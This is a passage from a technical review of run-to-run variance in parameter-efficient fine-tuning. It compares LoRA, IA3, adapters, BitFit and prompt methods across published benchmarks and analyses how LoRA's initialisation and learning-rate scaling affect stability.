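| IA3 | 64.7 ± 3.3 | 95.0 ± 0.4 | 89.0 ± 0.3 | 94.2 ± 0.3 | 37.1 ± 3.2 |
| BitFit | 65.0 ± 4.6 | 95.4 ± 1.8 | 86.2 ± 1.3 | 93.4 ± 0.1 | 34.5 ± 10.2 |
| LNTuning | 47.2 ± 0.2 | 77.7 ± 0.8 | 53.6 ± 0.4 | 64.0 ± 0.1 | 58.6 ± 0.2 |
| Prompt tuning | 43.4 ± 0.9 | 74.9 ± 4.5 | 54.8 ± 1.1 | 35.2 ± 5.7 | 58.7 ± 1.0 |
| Prefix tuning | 79.3 ± 8.1 | 69.6 ± 4.4 | 67.8 ± 20.8 | 29.1 ± 1.5 | 18.3 ± 7.5 |
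| P-tuning | 96.6 ± 3.5 | 49.9 ± 27.7 | 96.2 ± 1.8 | 33.4 ± 34.2 | 28.5 ± 19.0 |
| Untuned model | 47.0 | 73.8 | 56.7 | 62.2 | 43.6 |

Scores still varied between runs with a bigger and better model. LoRA's deviation on CB was 9.6 with RoBERTa and 13.0 with the bigger model, a difference well within the uncertainty of five runs. On COPA, LoRA's score rose from 66 to 97 per cent and its deviation fell from 9.1 to 3.4, but scores so close to 100 also have less room to vary upwards. LoRA on WSC and P-tuning on HellaSwag have deviations larger than their means. Since no score can be below zero, some of those runs must have scored very low and others far above the mean, so hardly any scored near it.

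Belanec and colleagues write that IA3 had the lowest standard deviations on average, but in their results the average over the seven datasets is 1.1 for IA3 and 0.3 for LNTuning. LNTuning's scores are within about four points of the untuned model's on CB, COPA, SVAMP, HellaSwag and the grammaticality task CoLA, so these runs appear to have barely changed the model, which would have left them little room to differ. The claim about IA3 is defensible if one excludes LNTuning and prompt tuning, which also stayed close to the untuned model on several datasets, because IA3 has the smallest average deviation among the methods that clearly learned something.

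The other problem, which is harder to resolve, is that some scores from the stability runs are inconsistent with the benchmark's main results, even though both come from the same model and methods.

| Method and dataset | Stability runs | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| P-tuning on CB | 96.6 | 6.0 |
| P-tuning on COPA | 49.9 | 92.3 |
| P-tuning on SVAMP | 96.2 | 30.7 |
| Prefix tuning on COPA | 69.6 | 7.5 |
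| LNTuning on COPA | 77.7 | 97.7 |
| LoRA on CB | 84.6 | 83.9 |

The main runs lasted 10 epochs instead of 20. Longer training might well make a useless P-tuning run on CB good, since CB is so small that an epoch has only about 56 updates. But longer training is a poor explanation for the scores that fell, because every run kept the weights with the lowest validation loss. Differences between seeds can't explain LNTuning's 20-point drop on COPA either, since the deviation there is only 0.8. Until someone repeats these runs, the figures for P-tuning, prefix tuning and LNTuning are weak evidence about those methods. Belanec and colleagues consider P-tuning unusable in this set-up without adjusting its settings further.

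Some failures in the main results look very different from those in the RoBERTa experiments because of the choice of metric. P-tuning and prefix tuning both score 0.0 on WSC, which is measured by F1. A model that always answers "false" has an F1 of zero, but its accuracy would be the majority-class score. The models may therefore be failing in much the same way in both studies.

The comparison between LoRA and IA3 is the most informative result in this benchmark. With five runs per method, a difference in standard deviation is detectable only when one is at least about 3.1 times the other, and LoRA's is more than 3.5 times IA3's on all seven datasets. LoRA also has the higher average on every dataset except WSC. On CB it leads by 20 points, so a typical LoRA run there would still beat a typical IA3 run, even though LoRA's results vary more.

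### Three encoders with 1,000 examples

*Fighting Randomness with Randomness* (Pecher, Cegin and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to reduce run-to-run spread and compares it with untreated baseline runs. For these baselines, the researchers trained the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on 1,000 labelled examples from each of seven datasets, keeping the examples fixed and using 20 seeds. They used full fine-tuning, LoRA, IA3 and UniPELT, which combines LoRA, adapters and prefix tuning. LoRA, IA3 and UniPELT train about 2, 0.5 and 10 per cent of the parameters respectively.

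Two of the datasets show the range of results. MRPC is the paraphrase task, and SNIPS is the task of classifying requests to a voice assistant into seven types. Scores are F1 averaged over the classes.

| Dataset and model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | IA3 | UniPELT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC, BERT | 62.7 ± 1.5 | 61.7 ± 6.4 | 62.7 ± 1.0 | 63.8 ± 0.8 |
| MRPC, RoBERTa | 65.6 ± 1.7 | 64.2 ± 1.6 | 58.6 ± 4.5 | 62.4 ± 7.5 |
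| MRPC, ALBERT | 60.1 ± 2.4 | 48.5 ± 14.8 | 51.4 ± 10.6 | 58.9 ± 1.8 |
| SNIPS, BERT | 98.0 ± 0.1 | 98.1 ± 0.1 | 97.6 ± 0.3 | 97.6 ± 0.2 |
| SNIPS, RoBERTa | 98.4 ± 0.1 | 98.3 ± 0.1 | 98.1 ± 0.2 | 98.4 ± 0.1 |
| SNIPS, ALBERT | 97.2 ± 0.2 | 87.1 ± 27.9 | 96.3 ± 0.7 | 83.8 ± 7.4 |

With BERT and RoBERTa, most results at this size are steady. On five of the seven datasets (all except MRPC and CoLA), no method has a deviation above 1.4 points with either model. On MRPC, the methods differ in steadiness, and the unsteady ones vary by model. LoRA is unsteady with BERT, UniPELT and IA3 with RoBERTa, and LoRA and IA3 with ALBERT.

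LoRA's standard deviation of 6.4 for BERT on MRPC could again come from one run. A single score of about 35 among 19 that average 63 would produce it, and a model that gives every pair the same label scores in that region.

The result for LoRA with ALBERT on SNIPS fits a collapse even more closely. With seven equally common classes, a model that always predicts the same label has an average F1 of 3.6. If two of the 20 runs did this and the other 18 averaged 96.4, the mean would be 87.1 and the standard deviation about 28, which matches the reported results. Pecher and colleagues confirm that some runs failed and leave them out of their plots, so the methods look much steadier in the plots than in the tables.

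ALBERT did badly with parameter-efficient methods on nearly every dataset. LoRA's deviation across runs was above 10 points on all seven datasets, while full fine-tuning's was above 4 points only on CoLA. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so changing one matrix affects every layer, which may make the model easier to damage. Another possible cause is the learning rate, which Pecher and colleagues set to 0.0001 for LoRA on ALBERT and 0.00001 for LoRA on RoBERTa. Their experiments don't separate these explanations.

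In Pecher and colleagues' experiments, parameter-efficient methods usually varied more between runs than full fine-tuning did. Across three models, seven datasets and three parameter-efficient methods, the parameter-efficient method had the larger deviation in 50 of 63 comparisons. For LoRA alone it was 19 of 21. Many of these differences are small, and only nine of LoRA's 19 exceed the factor of 1.6 needed with 20 runs, but a large majority are in the same direction. Pecher and colleagues nevertheless suggest training fewer parameters to address instability when labelled data is limited, citing CoLA with BERT, where UniPELT had a deviation of 0.4 and full fine-tuning had 0.7. The next section covers whether a smaller version of the same method is steadier.

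### Similar variances when there is plenty of data

In some experiments, results varied less between runs. In *MetaTT*, Lopez-Piqueres, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) replaced LoRA's separate matrices with one chain of small tensors shared across all layers of the model, which considerably reduces the number of trained parameters. They compared it with LoRA on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, after training on about 170,000 commonsense questions with three seeds. Averaged over eight tests, LoRA at rank 16 scored 70.0 with a standard error of 0.5, and MetaTT at rank 64 scored 69.2 with a standard error of 0.2.

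A standard error measures the uncertainty of a mean and is smaller than the standard deviation of the same runs. Multiplying these standard errors by √3, the square root of the number of runs, makes them comparable with the earlier figures and gives standard deviations of about 0.9 for LoRA and 0.3 for MetaTT. Three runs of each method are too few to distinguish a ratio of this size, so the two may vary by similar amounts. LoRA's standard error at rank 8 was 0.02, 25 times smaller than at rank 16, but this probably reflects the use of only three seeds more than the difference in rank.

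Lopez-Piqueres and colleagues also tuned RoBERTa on the full GLUE datasets, where results varied little between runs only when training worked. At rank 24, MetaTT had a standard error of at most 0.7 points on any task. At rank 64, it scored 77 with a standard error of 12 on QNLI and 72 with a standard error of 15 on SST-2, because some runs did not train. They attribute these failures partly to the starting values and partly to the difficulty of training a chain like MetaTT's. One LoRA run also failed, on MRPC with the large version of RoBERTa. The failures on QNLI occurred even though it has more than 100,000 training examples.

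### What carries over from one study to another

More data usually narrows the spread among working runs. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the deviation of full fine-tuning on QNLI fell from 6.5 with 500 examples to 0.4 with 5,000 and 0.2 with 50,000, although a single collapsed run may account for most of the 6.5. When Pecher and colleagues fully fine-tuned BERT on TREC, which sorts questions into six types, the deviation fell from 4.3 with 30 examples per class to 0.7 with 1,000 examples in total.

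More data seems to reduce ordinary scatter between runs more than it prevents occasional collapse. P-tuning had its largest deviation, 34.2, on HellaSwag with tens of thousands of examples. When Pecher and colleagues trained LoRA on BERT with all the CoLA data instead of 1,000 examples, the deviation rose from 0.9 to 8.3. One run in 20 that classified every sentence as acceptable would account for the increase.

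On CB, scores vary widely between runs with both RoBERTa and Llama 3, for nearly every method that learns the task. Prompt and prefix methods tend to be either unstable or almost useless with both models, though the evidence for Llama 3 is weaker here because its benchmark contains conflicting scores.

LoRA varies less between runs than full fine-tuning in some settings and more in others. Its deviation is about a tenth of full fine-tuning's for RoBERTa on QNLI with 500 examples, and about equal to it for RoBERTa on MRPC with 1,000. It is four times as large for BERT on the same MRPC data and more than 100 times as large for ALBERT on SNIPS. Most of the difference between these ratios comes from whether one or two runs collapsed.

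IA3's advantage over LoRA depends equally on the set-up. It was steadier on all seven datasets with Llama 3 and on all seven with ALBERT. But it had the larger deviation on five of seven with BERT and four of seven with RoBERTa, even though it has no random starting values of its own and trains far fewer parameters. The learning rate may explain part of the difference. Belanec and colleagues trained IA3 at 0.00005, the rate they used for every method, while Pecher and colleagues chose a rate 150 times higher after a search. A method that takes very small steps can look steady because it stays near its starting point. IA3's score of 65 on CB, 20 points below LoRA's, is consistent with that.

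## Choosing a method and the number of trainable parameters

Choosing a method usually also means choosing how many parameters to train, by setting LoRA's rank, an adapter's bottleneck width or a prefix's number of positions. BitFit and IA3 leave little choice of size. A common recommendation is to train fewer parameters so that results vary less between runs. The evidence for this is mixed, and the best theoretical argument for it concerns a different kind of stability.

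### The case for training fewer parameters

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, treat all these methods as sparse fine-tuning, in which at most a share p of the parameters may change. They count an adapter or a LoRA matrix as part of an enlarged model that starts out with the same outputs as the pretrained one. Let θ⁰ be the pretrained values, θ the tuned values, and M a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each trainable parameter and a 0 for each frozen one. Freezing then amounts to minimising an upper bound on

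L(θ) + ‖(I − M)(θ − θ⁰)‖²,

the ordinary loss plus a penalty for moving the frozen parameters. A penalty of this kind is a form of regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data.

The next step is a bound on how much the result depends on any one training example. Take a training set S of n examples, remove one example z_i, train again, and compare the two models' losses on z_i. If A(S) stands for the parameters that training on S produces, and S^i for the set without z_i, the average change satisfies

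E|ℓ(A(S^i), z_i) − ℓ(A(S), z_i)| ≤ 2ρ² / ((Λ_min + 2(1 − p)) n).

Here ρ limits how quickly the loss can change with the parameters, and Λ_min is the smallest curvature of the training loss at its minimum. Removing an example changes the loss surface slightly, which can move the minimum a long way where the surface is nearly flat. The penalty adds curvature in the frozen directions, so the minimum moves less.

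The bound gives a reason to freeze most of a model, but hardly any reason to prefer a small LoRA to a larger one. Suppose Λ_min is zero, which is plausible when a model has far more parameters than examples. Full fine-tuning (p = 1) then has no finite bound. Training 2 per cent of the parameters gives a bound of 1.020ρ²/n, and training 0.2 per cent gives 1.002ρ²/n, so a tenfold cut in trainable parameters lowers the bound by less than 2 per cent.

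Sensitivity to the training data also differs from variation between runs. In the theorem, each dataset S leads to one result, A(S), and training always reaches a minimum. In practice, the same data can lead to different results with different seeds, and a collapsed run may never get near a good minimum. A method's result could therefore change little when any single training example is removed, yet still vary with the starting values.

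Fu and colleagues measured both quantities. They tuned RoBERTa-base on seven small and medium-sized tasks, first with ten seeds and then on ten training sets, each missing a random tenth of the examples. They aimed to train 0.5 per cent of the parameters with every method except full fine-tuning. The table gives the standard deviation in points, averaged over the tasks.

| Method | Ten seeds | Ten reduced training sets |
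|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.60 | 2.83 |
| Randomly chosen parameters | 2.46 | 2.38 |
| BitFit | 2.43 | 2.86 |
| Adapter | 2.35 | 2.79 |
| LoRA | 2.24 | 2.30 |
| DiffPruning | 3.57 | 3.72 |
| Parameters with the largest gradients | 1.51 | 1.96 |

LoRA varied less between seeds than full fine-tuning on six of the seven tasks. But with ten runs of each method, one standard deviation has to be about twice the other for the difference to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and none of the seven differences is that large. The differences are bigger among methods with similar numbers of trainable parameters. DiffPruning, which keeps changing which parameters it trains, varied most. On CB, its training error jumped back almost to its initial value each time the selection changed. Fu and colleagues' own method varied least. It selects the parameters with the largest gradients early in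 training and then keeps that selection.

They also varied the size of their own method from 2 per cent of the parameters down to 0.02 per cent. On most tasks the deviation shrank at first, but below a certain size the models became unstable and scores dropped sharply. Training error rose at the same point, so the models had too few trainable parameters to fit even their training examples.

### Three sizes of three methods on COPA

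Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test of how the number of trainable parameters affects results when data is scarce. They trained small, medium and large versions of three methods on COPA, with 20 runs of each. The adapters had bottleneck widths of 12, 48 and 384, the prefixes had 32, 64 and 128 positions, and the LoRA ranks were 8, 16 and 32.

| Method | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
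| Adapter | 68.0 ± 3.42 | 68.45 ± 4.17 | 65.9 ± 5.42 |
| Prefix tuning | 55.35 ± 4.71 | 55.35 ± 5.07 | 52.1 ± 5.24 |
| LoRA | 66.4 ± 9.05 | 62.4 ± 8.99 | 59.8 ± 9.24 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that fewer parameters make each method more stable. The adapter results support this, but the difference falls just short of significance with 20 runs, with the largest deviation 1.58 times the smallest. The prefix results are little help in testing the conclusion because these models score close to guessing. LoRA's three deviations are practically identical.

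The comparison is also uneven, because the large adapters have about 31 times as many parameters as the small ones, while the LoRA ranks cover only a factor of four. A wider range of ranks might have shown a trend. Chen and colleagues also plotted the distribution of scores. All three methods, including LoRA, had narrower peaks at the small sizes, but also a tendency towards outliers, which may have kept LoRA's deviation high.

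The stronger reason to choose rank 8 for LoRA here is its average, which is 6.6 points higher than at rank 32. Adapter size affects how adapters compare with other methods. Adapters and LoRA were level in the main results on COPA, which used the largest adapter. The smallest adapter scores slightly higher than LoRA at rank 8, and its deviation is little more than a third of LoRA's.

That advantage may not carry over to another set-up. Fu and colleagues trained LoRA on COPA with RoBERTa-base and got 69.7 ± 2.83 over ten seeds, while Chen and colleagues got 66.4 ± 9.05. Chance alone can't plausibly explain a threefold difference in deviation. The two groups used different software and stopping rules, and either difference could matter more than changing the rank.

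### When a larger size looks steadier

*How Small Can You Go?* (Rathor and Azzam, 2026) found the opposite trend in text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query. Rathor and Azzam tuned T5-small, a model with 60 million parameters, on 5,000 examples. They trained every configuration for three epochs at the same learning rate, with three seeds. Scores are the percentage of queries that exactly matched the reference.

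| Configuration | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 2 | 38.6 | 27.8 | 27.6 | 6.3 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 45.8 | 38.6 | 38.8 | 4.1 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 53.4 | 45.0 | 49.0 | 4.2 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 59.6 | 55.2 | 52.4 | 3.6 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 60.4 | 58.0 | 58.2 | 1.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 71.2 | 70.0 | 69.8 | 0.8 |
| LoRA, rank 8, on an 8-bit model | 52.8 | 53.8 | 53.8 | 0.6 |

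The standard deviation falls almost steadily as the number of parameters grows, but each value comes from only three runs. If ranks 2 and 16 had the same true standard deviation, a difference at least as large as the observed one (6.3 against 3.6) would occur about half the time. The difference between rank 2 and full fine-tuning is harder to attribute to chance, since one that large would occur only about 3 per cent of the time if their true standard deviations were equal. However, this is the most extreme pair in the first six rows, so the evidence is weaker than the 3 per cent suggests.

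The rows are also less independent than they seem. Seed 42 gave the best score in all of the first six, perhaps because it produced a favourable order of examples, so one lucky seed contributes to the deviation at every rank. The last row has the same rank and number of trained parameters as the third, but its deviation is a seventh as large. Rathor and Azzam suggest that storing the frozen model in 8-bit numbers has a regularising effect, but with three seeds, luck is about as good an explanation.

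Still, it makes sense that very small ranks would be unsteady here. The average score rises from 31 at rank 2 to 59 at rank 32, so the small ranks had probably not finished learning after three epochs. A run stopped while its score is still climbing will be sensitive to anything that speeds up or slows down learning. A higher learning rate or longer training might narrow the gap between small and large ranks. A later section covers how rank and learning rate interact.

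Recent theory offers another reason. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*, ask when LoRA's training loss has no bad local minima, meaning points where training can get stuck although a better solution exists. For LoRA on a single weight matrix, they prove that there are none if

r / r* > (2δ/(1 − δ))².

Here r is the LoRA rank, r* is the rank of the best possible update, and δ, which depends partly on the training data, measures how uneven the curvature of the loss is across low-rank directions. At δ = 1/3, any rank above r* is enough. At δ = 0.5 the rank has to exceed four times r*, and at δ = 0.6, nine times. If the rank is not above this threshold, bad minima may exist, and different seeds could then end up in different ones. Once the rank is above the threshold, raising it further does not strengthen the guarantee. In practice,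 r* and δ are unknown when choosing a rank. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller rank may work well.

In models that take images as well as text, training more parameters can raise or lower the variation between runs, depending on the method and the dataset. Zhou, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for MultiModal Large Language Models*, tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 with four different numbers of trainable parameters, using three seeds for each. The model had already been trained on OKVQA, a set of questions about images, but not on ScienceQA. The table lists the standard deviations from the fewest trainable parameters to the most.

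| Method and sizes | OKVQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, width 32, 64, 128, 256 | 0.21, 0.60, 0.20, 0.84 | 3.12, 2.75, 1.80, 1.91 |
| LoRA, rank 16, 32, 64, 128 | 0.53, 0.27, 0.20, 0.12 | 0.32, 0.92, 0.85, 0.85 |
| Prefix tuning, 10, 20, 30, 40 positions | 0.10, 0.20, 0.06, 0.27 | 2.62, 1.11, 0.78, 19.20 |

Zhou and colleagues concluded from this that adapters become steadier with fewer parameters on OKVQA and less steady on ScienceQA, and that LoRA does the reverse. But with three runs per size, one standard deviation has to be more than six times another for the difference to be significant, and no pair of sizes for adapters or LoRA comes close. Size may therefore have no effect on how steady those two methods are. The clear exception is the longest prefix on ScienceQA, which averaged 56.2. Two runs at about 67 and one at 34 would give that average and standard deviation, so the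 cause may again be a single failed run.

### Sensitivity to altered inputs and gains from more data

*Look Within or Beyond?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, ACL 2026) argues that full fine-tuning is more robust than parameter-efficient tuning. It claims that parameter-efficient updates are easier to disturb because a method confined to a few directions can't correct for a disturbance in any other direction. This argument doesn't hold in general, because one step of the proof requires H³ to exceed H for every positive-definite matrix H, which is false if H has an eigenvalue below one (0.5³ is only 0.125).

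In their experiments, RoBERTa-base with LoRA scored 90.0 on ordinary GLUE tasks and 30.9 on versions reworded to mislead models. Full fine-tuning scored 88.7 and 36.6. These results are relevant to someone who expects hostile or unusual inputs, but they concern altered test inputs rather than seeds, so they don't directly show whether a second run will match the first.

The same paper has a theorem on the value of extra data, which assumes that the gap between training and test error is of order √(d/N) for full fine-tuning and √(k/N) for a parameter-efficient method, where N is the number of examples and d and k are the numbers of trained parameters. Since d is much larger than k, each new example reduces the gap more with full fine-tuning. (The ratio of the two rates should be √(k/d), not the k/d in the paper.) But full fine-tuning gains more only because it starts with a larger gap. At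 any given N, the formulas give a smaller gap for the parameter-efficient method, which makes it the better choice by this measure, provided that it can fit the task.

To test this, the researchers tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on five classification tasks with 5 to 200 examples per class and five seeds. These are the averages over the five tasks.

| Examples per class | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
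|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 85.3 | 86.7 | 87.4 | 89.4 | 87.4 | 91.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 84.3 | 86.0 | 87.6 | 89.6 | 90.9 | 92.0 |

LoRA beats full fine-tuning by about a point with 5 or 10 examples per class, and full fine-tuning is slightly ahead from 20 onwards. The only large gap, at 100 examples, comes from one task, the news-classification dataset AG News, where LoRA's score drops from 91.6 to 67.6 and then recovers to 90.4 with 200 examples. Without it, LoRA would be ahead by 1.5 points at 100.

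The comparison with other parameter-efficient methods is less useful because some of them may have been undertrained. Prefix tuning and adapters mostly stayed near 50 per cent accuracy on SST-2, about what guessing between its two labels would give. The highest learning rate in the search was 0.00008, less than half of what Zhou and colleagues used for LoRA on a model of similar size.

The reported deviations are also doubtful. At four different training sizes, the adapters average exactly 50.92 on SST-2, the score for always predicting the majority label, yet the deviations range from 1.1 to 2.1. The deviation would be zero if every run had predicted only that label, and runs that differed would be unlikely to average the same score four times. These deviations are therefore not good evidence of whether LoRA or full fine-tuning varies less between runs.

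### How much the choice of method matters

With very few examples, the format of the task can matter more than the number of trained parameters. In *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters*, Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021) tuned RoBERTa-large and a large version of ALBERT on eight classification tasks with 16 training examples per class. Each model filled a blank in a natural-language prompt with a label word. In sentiment classification, for example, the prompt adds "It was" and a blank after the review, and the label words are "great" and "terrible".

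Logan and colleagues compared five ways of tuning RoBERTa-large, from training about ten parameters at the output to training the whole model. Accuracy rose substantially up to BitFit, which trains about 100,000 parameters. Adapters, with about ten million, and full fine-tuning improved it little further or not at all. They then counted the tasks on which each method was best or statistically tied for best over ten random draws of the labelled examples. On RoBERTa, this was six tasks for BitFit and three for full fine-tuning. On ALBERT, it was eight for each.

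On RoBERTa, full fine-tuning with a classification head averages 61.3 over the eight tasks. Full fine-tuning with prompts averages 72.1, and training only the biases (BitFit) with prompts averages 72.6. Nearly all of the gain comes from using prompts. BitFit's advantage is that it matches full fine-tuning while training a thousandth of the parameters.

The prompt's wording can also affect accuracy. When Logan and colleagues removed everything from the prompt except the input and the blank, BitFit's average accuracy barely changed on RoBERTa but fell by about 9 points on ALBERT. These are average results, so they don't show which method varies least between runs. However, there is reason to expect BitFit to be steadier in this format, because the format needs no new classification head and a BitFit run therefore has no random starting values.

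With around 1,000 examples and careful tuning, many of the differences between methods shrink. In *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (CVPR 2025), Mai, Zhang and colleagues compared 14 methods on 19 image-classification tasks with 1,000 training images each. For every method, they searched over the learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and, where it applied, the size of the added module. They used 800 images for training and 200 for validation during the search, then trained on all 1,000.

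Thirteen of the 14 methods averaged between 74.7 and 77.6 per cent, and the other, a soft prompt at the input only, averaged 67.3. BitFit reached 75.6, LoRA 76.5 and the original adapter design 77.2, compared with 70.0 for full fine-tuning. Earlier studies had rated BitFit and some other simple methods much lower, which Mai and colleagues attribute to poor tuning and implementation.

The number of trainable parameters still made some difference on tasks unlike the model's pretraining. BitFit and LoRA both scored 82.6 per cent on ordinary photographs, but on tasks such as counting objects and estimating distances, BitFit scored 58.5, LoRA 61.0 and the adapters 62.1. Methods with similar accuracy also made different mistakes, so combining them can improve accuracy. These results come from image models, so they are only indirect evidence about text, but they suggest that a large gap between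 two parameter-efficient methods often comes from how well each was tuned.

### A starting point for 16, 100 and 1,000 examples

**With about 16 examples in all**, BitFit and a natural-language prompt are a reasonable first choice for an encoder. Logan and colleagues used at least 64 labels per task, including those for validation, so applying their result to 16 is an inference. For a large generative model, LoRA is better supported, because it did about as well as full fine-tuning on Llama 2 with five examples per class, or ten labels in a two-class task. Rank 8 is a cautious size. Preferring it to rank 1 or 2 is also an inference, based on the slow learning of small ranks in the text-to-SQL study and on rank 1's dependence on its random starting values, which the next section explains. There are too few examples to compare sizes, so it is best to fix the size before training.

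**With about 100 examples**, a small adapter (bottleneck width 12 to 48) is worth trying on an encoder, alongside BitFit with a prompt. These widths come from COPA, which has 360 training examples, and none of these studies tested them on 100. For a generative model, LoRA at rank 8 or 16 is still a sensible default. IA3 was steadier in the Llama 3 benchmark but much less accurate on CB. A validation set of 20 examples can reveal a method that has failed completely, but it can't separate two neighbouring ranks because each example changes accuracy by 5 percentage points.

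**With about 1,000 examples**, it makes sense to hold back about 200, as Mai and colleagues did, and compare two methods at two or three sizes, with several seeds for each. It also makes sense to include full fine-tuning of a small encoder, because it was usually steadier than the parameter-efficient methods in the experiments with BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT at this data size. If training error stays high in every run, the model may need a larger rank or a wider adapter, though a learning rate that is too low has the same effect. If the model learns the task in most runs but collapses in a few, these experiments don't show that a smaller rank or adapter would prevent the collapses.

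## Initialising LoRA matrices, adapters and the classification head

Pretraining supplies no values for a LoRA matrix, an adapter or a classification head, so the software usually draws them at random. The usual LoRA and adapter initialisations leave the pretrained model's behaviour unchanged or nearly so, whatever the seed, but the random values still determine which changes to the model are easiest to make in the first steps of training. With 64 examples in batches of 16, fifteen epochs take only 60 steps, which leaves little time to recover from poor initial values.

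### The first LoRA step

For an input x, a weight matrix with LoRA attached gives the output

z = Wx + sBAx,

where s = α/r. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to z, which shows how a change in the output would change the error. The chain rule then gives the gradients for the two LoRA matrices:

∂L/∂B = s g(Ax)ᵀ,  ∂L/∂A = s Bᵀg xᵀ.

LoRA normally starts with B at zero. The gradient for A is then zero too, so A stays where the seed put it and only B moves. After one plain gradient step with learning rate η, the weight matrix has in effect changed by

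sBA = −ηs² G AᵀA,

where G is the average of gxᵀ over the batch. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026), a paper on LoRA in reinforcement learning, gives the same formula without the factor s². Full fine-tuning would change W by −ηG. The extra factor AᵀA removes every part of the input that does not lie along the rows of A. At rank 8, an input of 4,096 numbers reaches B as only eight, and the seed decides which eight combinations these are. Adam rescales the individual entries of the step, but B still receives the input only as Ax.

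### How much luck a random draw involves

Suppose that everything a task needs from the input lies along one direction, a unit vector u with 4,096 entries, and that the rows of A are r random perpendicular directions. The rows capture some share of u's squared length. A full set of 4,096 perpendicular directions would capture all of it, and chance favours none of them, so r directions capture r/4096 on average. In d dimensions, the standard deviation of the share divided by its mean is

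√(2(d − r)/(r(d + 2))),

which is close to √(2/r) when r is much smaller than d.

| Rank | Average share | Relative spread | Unluckiest tenth of draws | Luckiest tenth of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.024% | 141% | below 0.016 × average | above 2.7 × average |
| 8 | 0.20% | 50% | below 0.44 × average | above 1.7 × average |
| 64 | 1.6% | 18% | below 0.78 × average | above 1.2 × average |

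At rank 1, one seed's LoRA initialisation can easily capture a hundred times as much of the useful direction as another's, but most seeds capture about the same amount at rank 64.

This illustration probably exaggerates the effect of chance in a real run. A model has many LoRA layers, each with its own random draw. If 64 adapted matrices mattered equally, the relative spread of their average share at rank 8 would be about 6 per cent instead of 50. Matrix A also starts learning at the second step, when B is no longer zero.

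In *LoRA-DA*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2025) compared training A with leaving it frozen at its random start. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 100,000 mathematics examples and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The model scored 41.5 with A frozen and 53.1 with A trained. A start computed from the training data raised the score by 7.9 points when A was frozen but by only 1.9 when A was trained, so training A made up for most of the disadvantage of a random start. Few-shot runs leave less time for that training.

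The evidence on rank only partly fits the idea that the random initialisation of A causes the spread between runs. According to the formula, LoRA results should vary half as much at rank 32 as at rank 8, but they varied equally at both ranks in Chen and colleagues' COPA experiments. In Rathor and Azzam's text-to-SQL runs, deviation fell by close to the predicted factor of four between rank 2 and rank 32, but there were only three seeds per rank.

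### Which matrix should start at zero

Either A or B has to start away from zero, because if both started at zero, both gradients would be zero and LoRA would never learn. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (Hayou, Ghosh and Yu, 2024) compares the usual choice, random A and zero B, with the reverse, zero A and random B. In the reverse case, training updates only A at first, and the random values in B restrict which outputs the layer can change.

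The two initialisations tolerate different learning rates, even though they look equivalent. Hayou and colleagues study how large the learning rate η can be as the model's width n grows, with the rank and number of steps fixed. They require feature stability, meaning that the LoRA output BAx stays bounded as n grows. The following argument is for Adam.

1. Adam changes each entry of A and B by about η per step, whatever the size of the gradient.
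2. Each entry of Ax is a sum of n terms. The changes to A follow the pattern of the input, so their effects add up, and Ax changes by about ηn.
3. If B started at zero, its entries are about η in size after a few steps. The output BAx is then about η × ηn = η²n, which stays bounded only if η shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/2).
4. If B started with random entries of about 1, the output changes by about ηn, so η has to shrink at least as fast as 1/n.

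Making a model four times as wide therefore halves the highest safe learning rate for the usual start and quarters it for the reverse start. At its highest safe rate, the reverse start hardly trains B, because B's entries are about 1 and change by only about 1/n.

The usual initialisation trains both matrices, but at a learning rate of n^(−1/2) the internal features Ax grow like √n while the final output stays bounded. Hayou and colleagues call this internal instability and warn that it can cause numerical problems. They therefore expect the best learning rate in practice to lie between 1/n and n^(−1/2).

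Their experiments mostly agree. On the inference task MNLI, RoBERTa-large's best accuracy over three seeds was 90.69 per cent with random A and 89.47 per cent with random B. The best learning rate was eight times higher with random A. On QNLI, random A was again more accurate, but the best learning rate was the same for both. The common LoRA software uses random A by default, so most users already have the better option.

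### Starting both matrices away from zero

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Zero Initialization*, asked whether either matrix needs to start at zero. They write every quantity as a power of the width n. The learning rate is n^e, the internal features Ax start at size n^a, and B's entries start at size n^b. A zero start corresponds to an exponent of minus infinity. After a few steps of Adam, Ax has size n^max(a, e + 1) and B's entries have size n^max(b, e).

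For both matrices to contribute to learning without the output growing or vanishing, three quantities should be of order 1. These are the change in the output from training A, the change from training B, and the output itself. In exponents, this means

max(b, e) + e + 1 = 0,
max(a, e + 1) + e = 0,
max(a, e + 1) + max(b, e) = 0.

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third leaves 2e + 1 = 0, so e = −1/2 and the learning rate must scale as n^(−1/2). Substituting this back gives a ≤ 1/2 and b ≤ −1/2. The conditions therefore fix how the learning rate scales but allow a wide choice of starting values, with zero as an extreme case.

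A non-zero B helps when the learning rate is too low. If B starts at zero, the change from training A is about η²n, so a tenfold cut in the learning rate η reduces it a hundredfold. If B's entries start at about n^(−1/2), the change is about η√n, and the same cut reduces it only tenfold.

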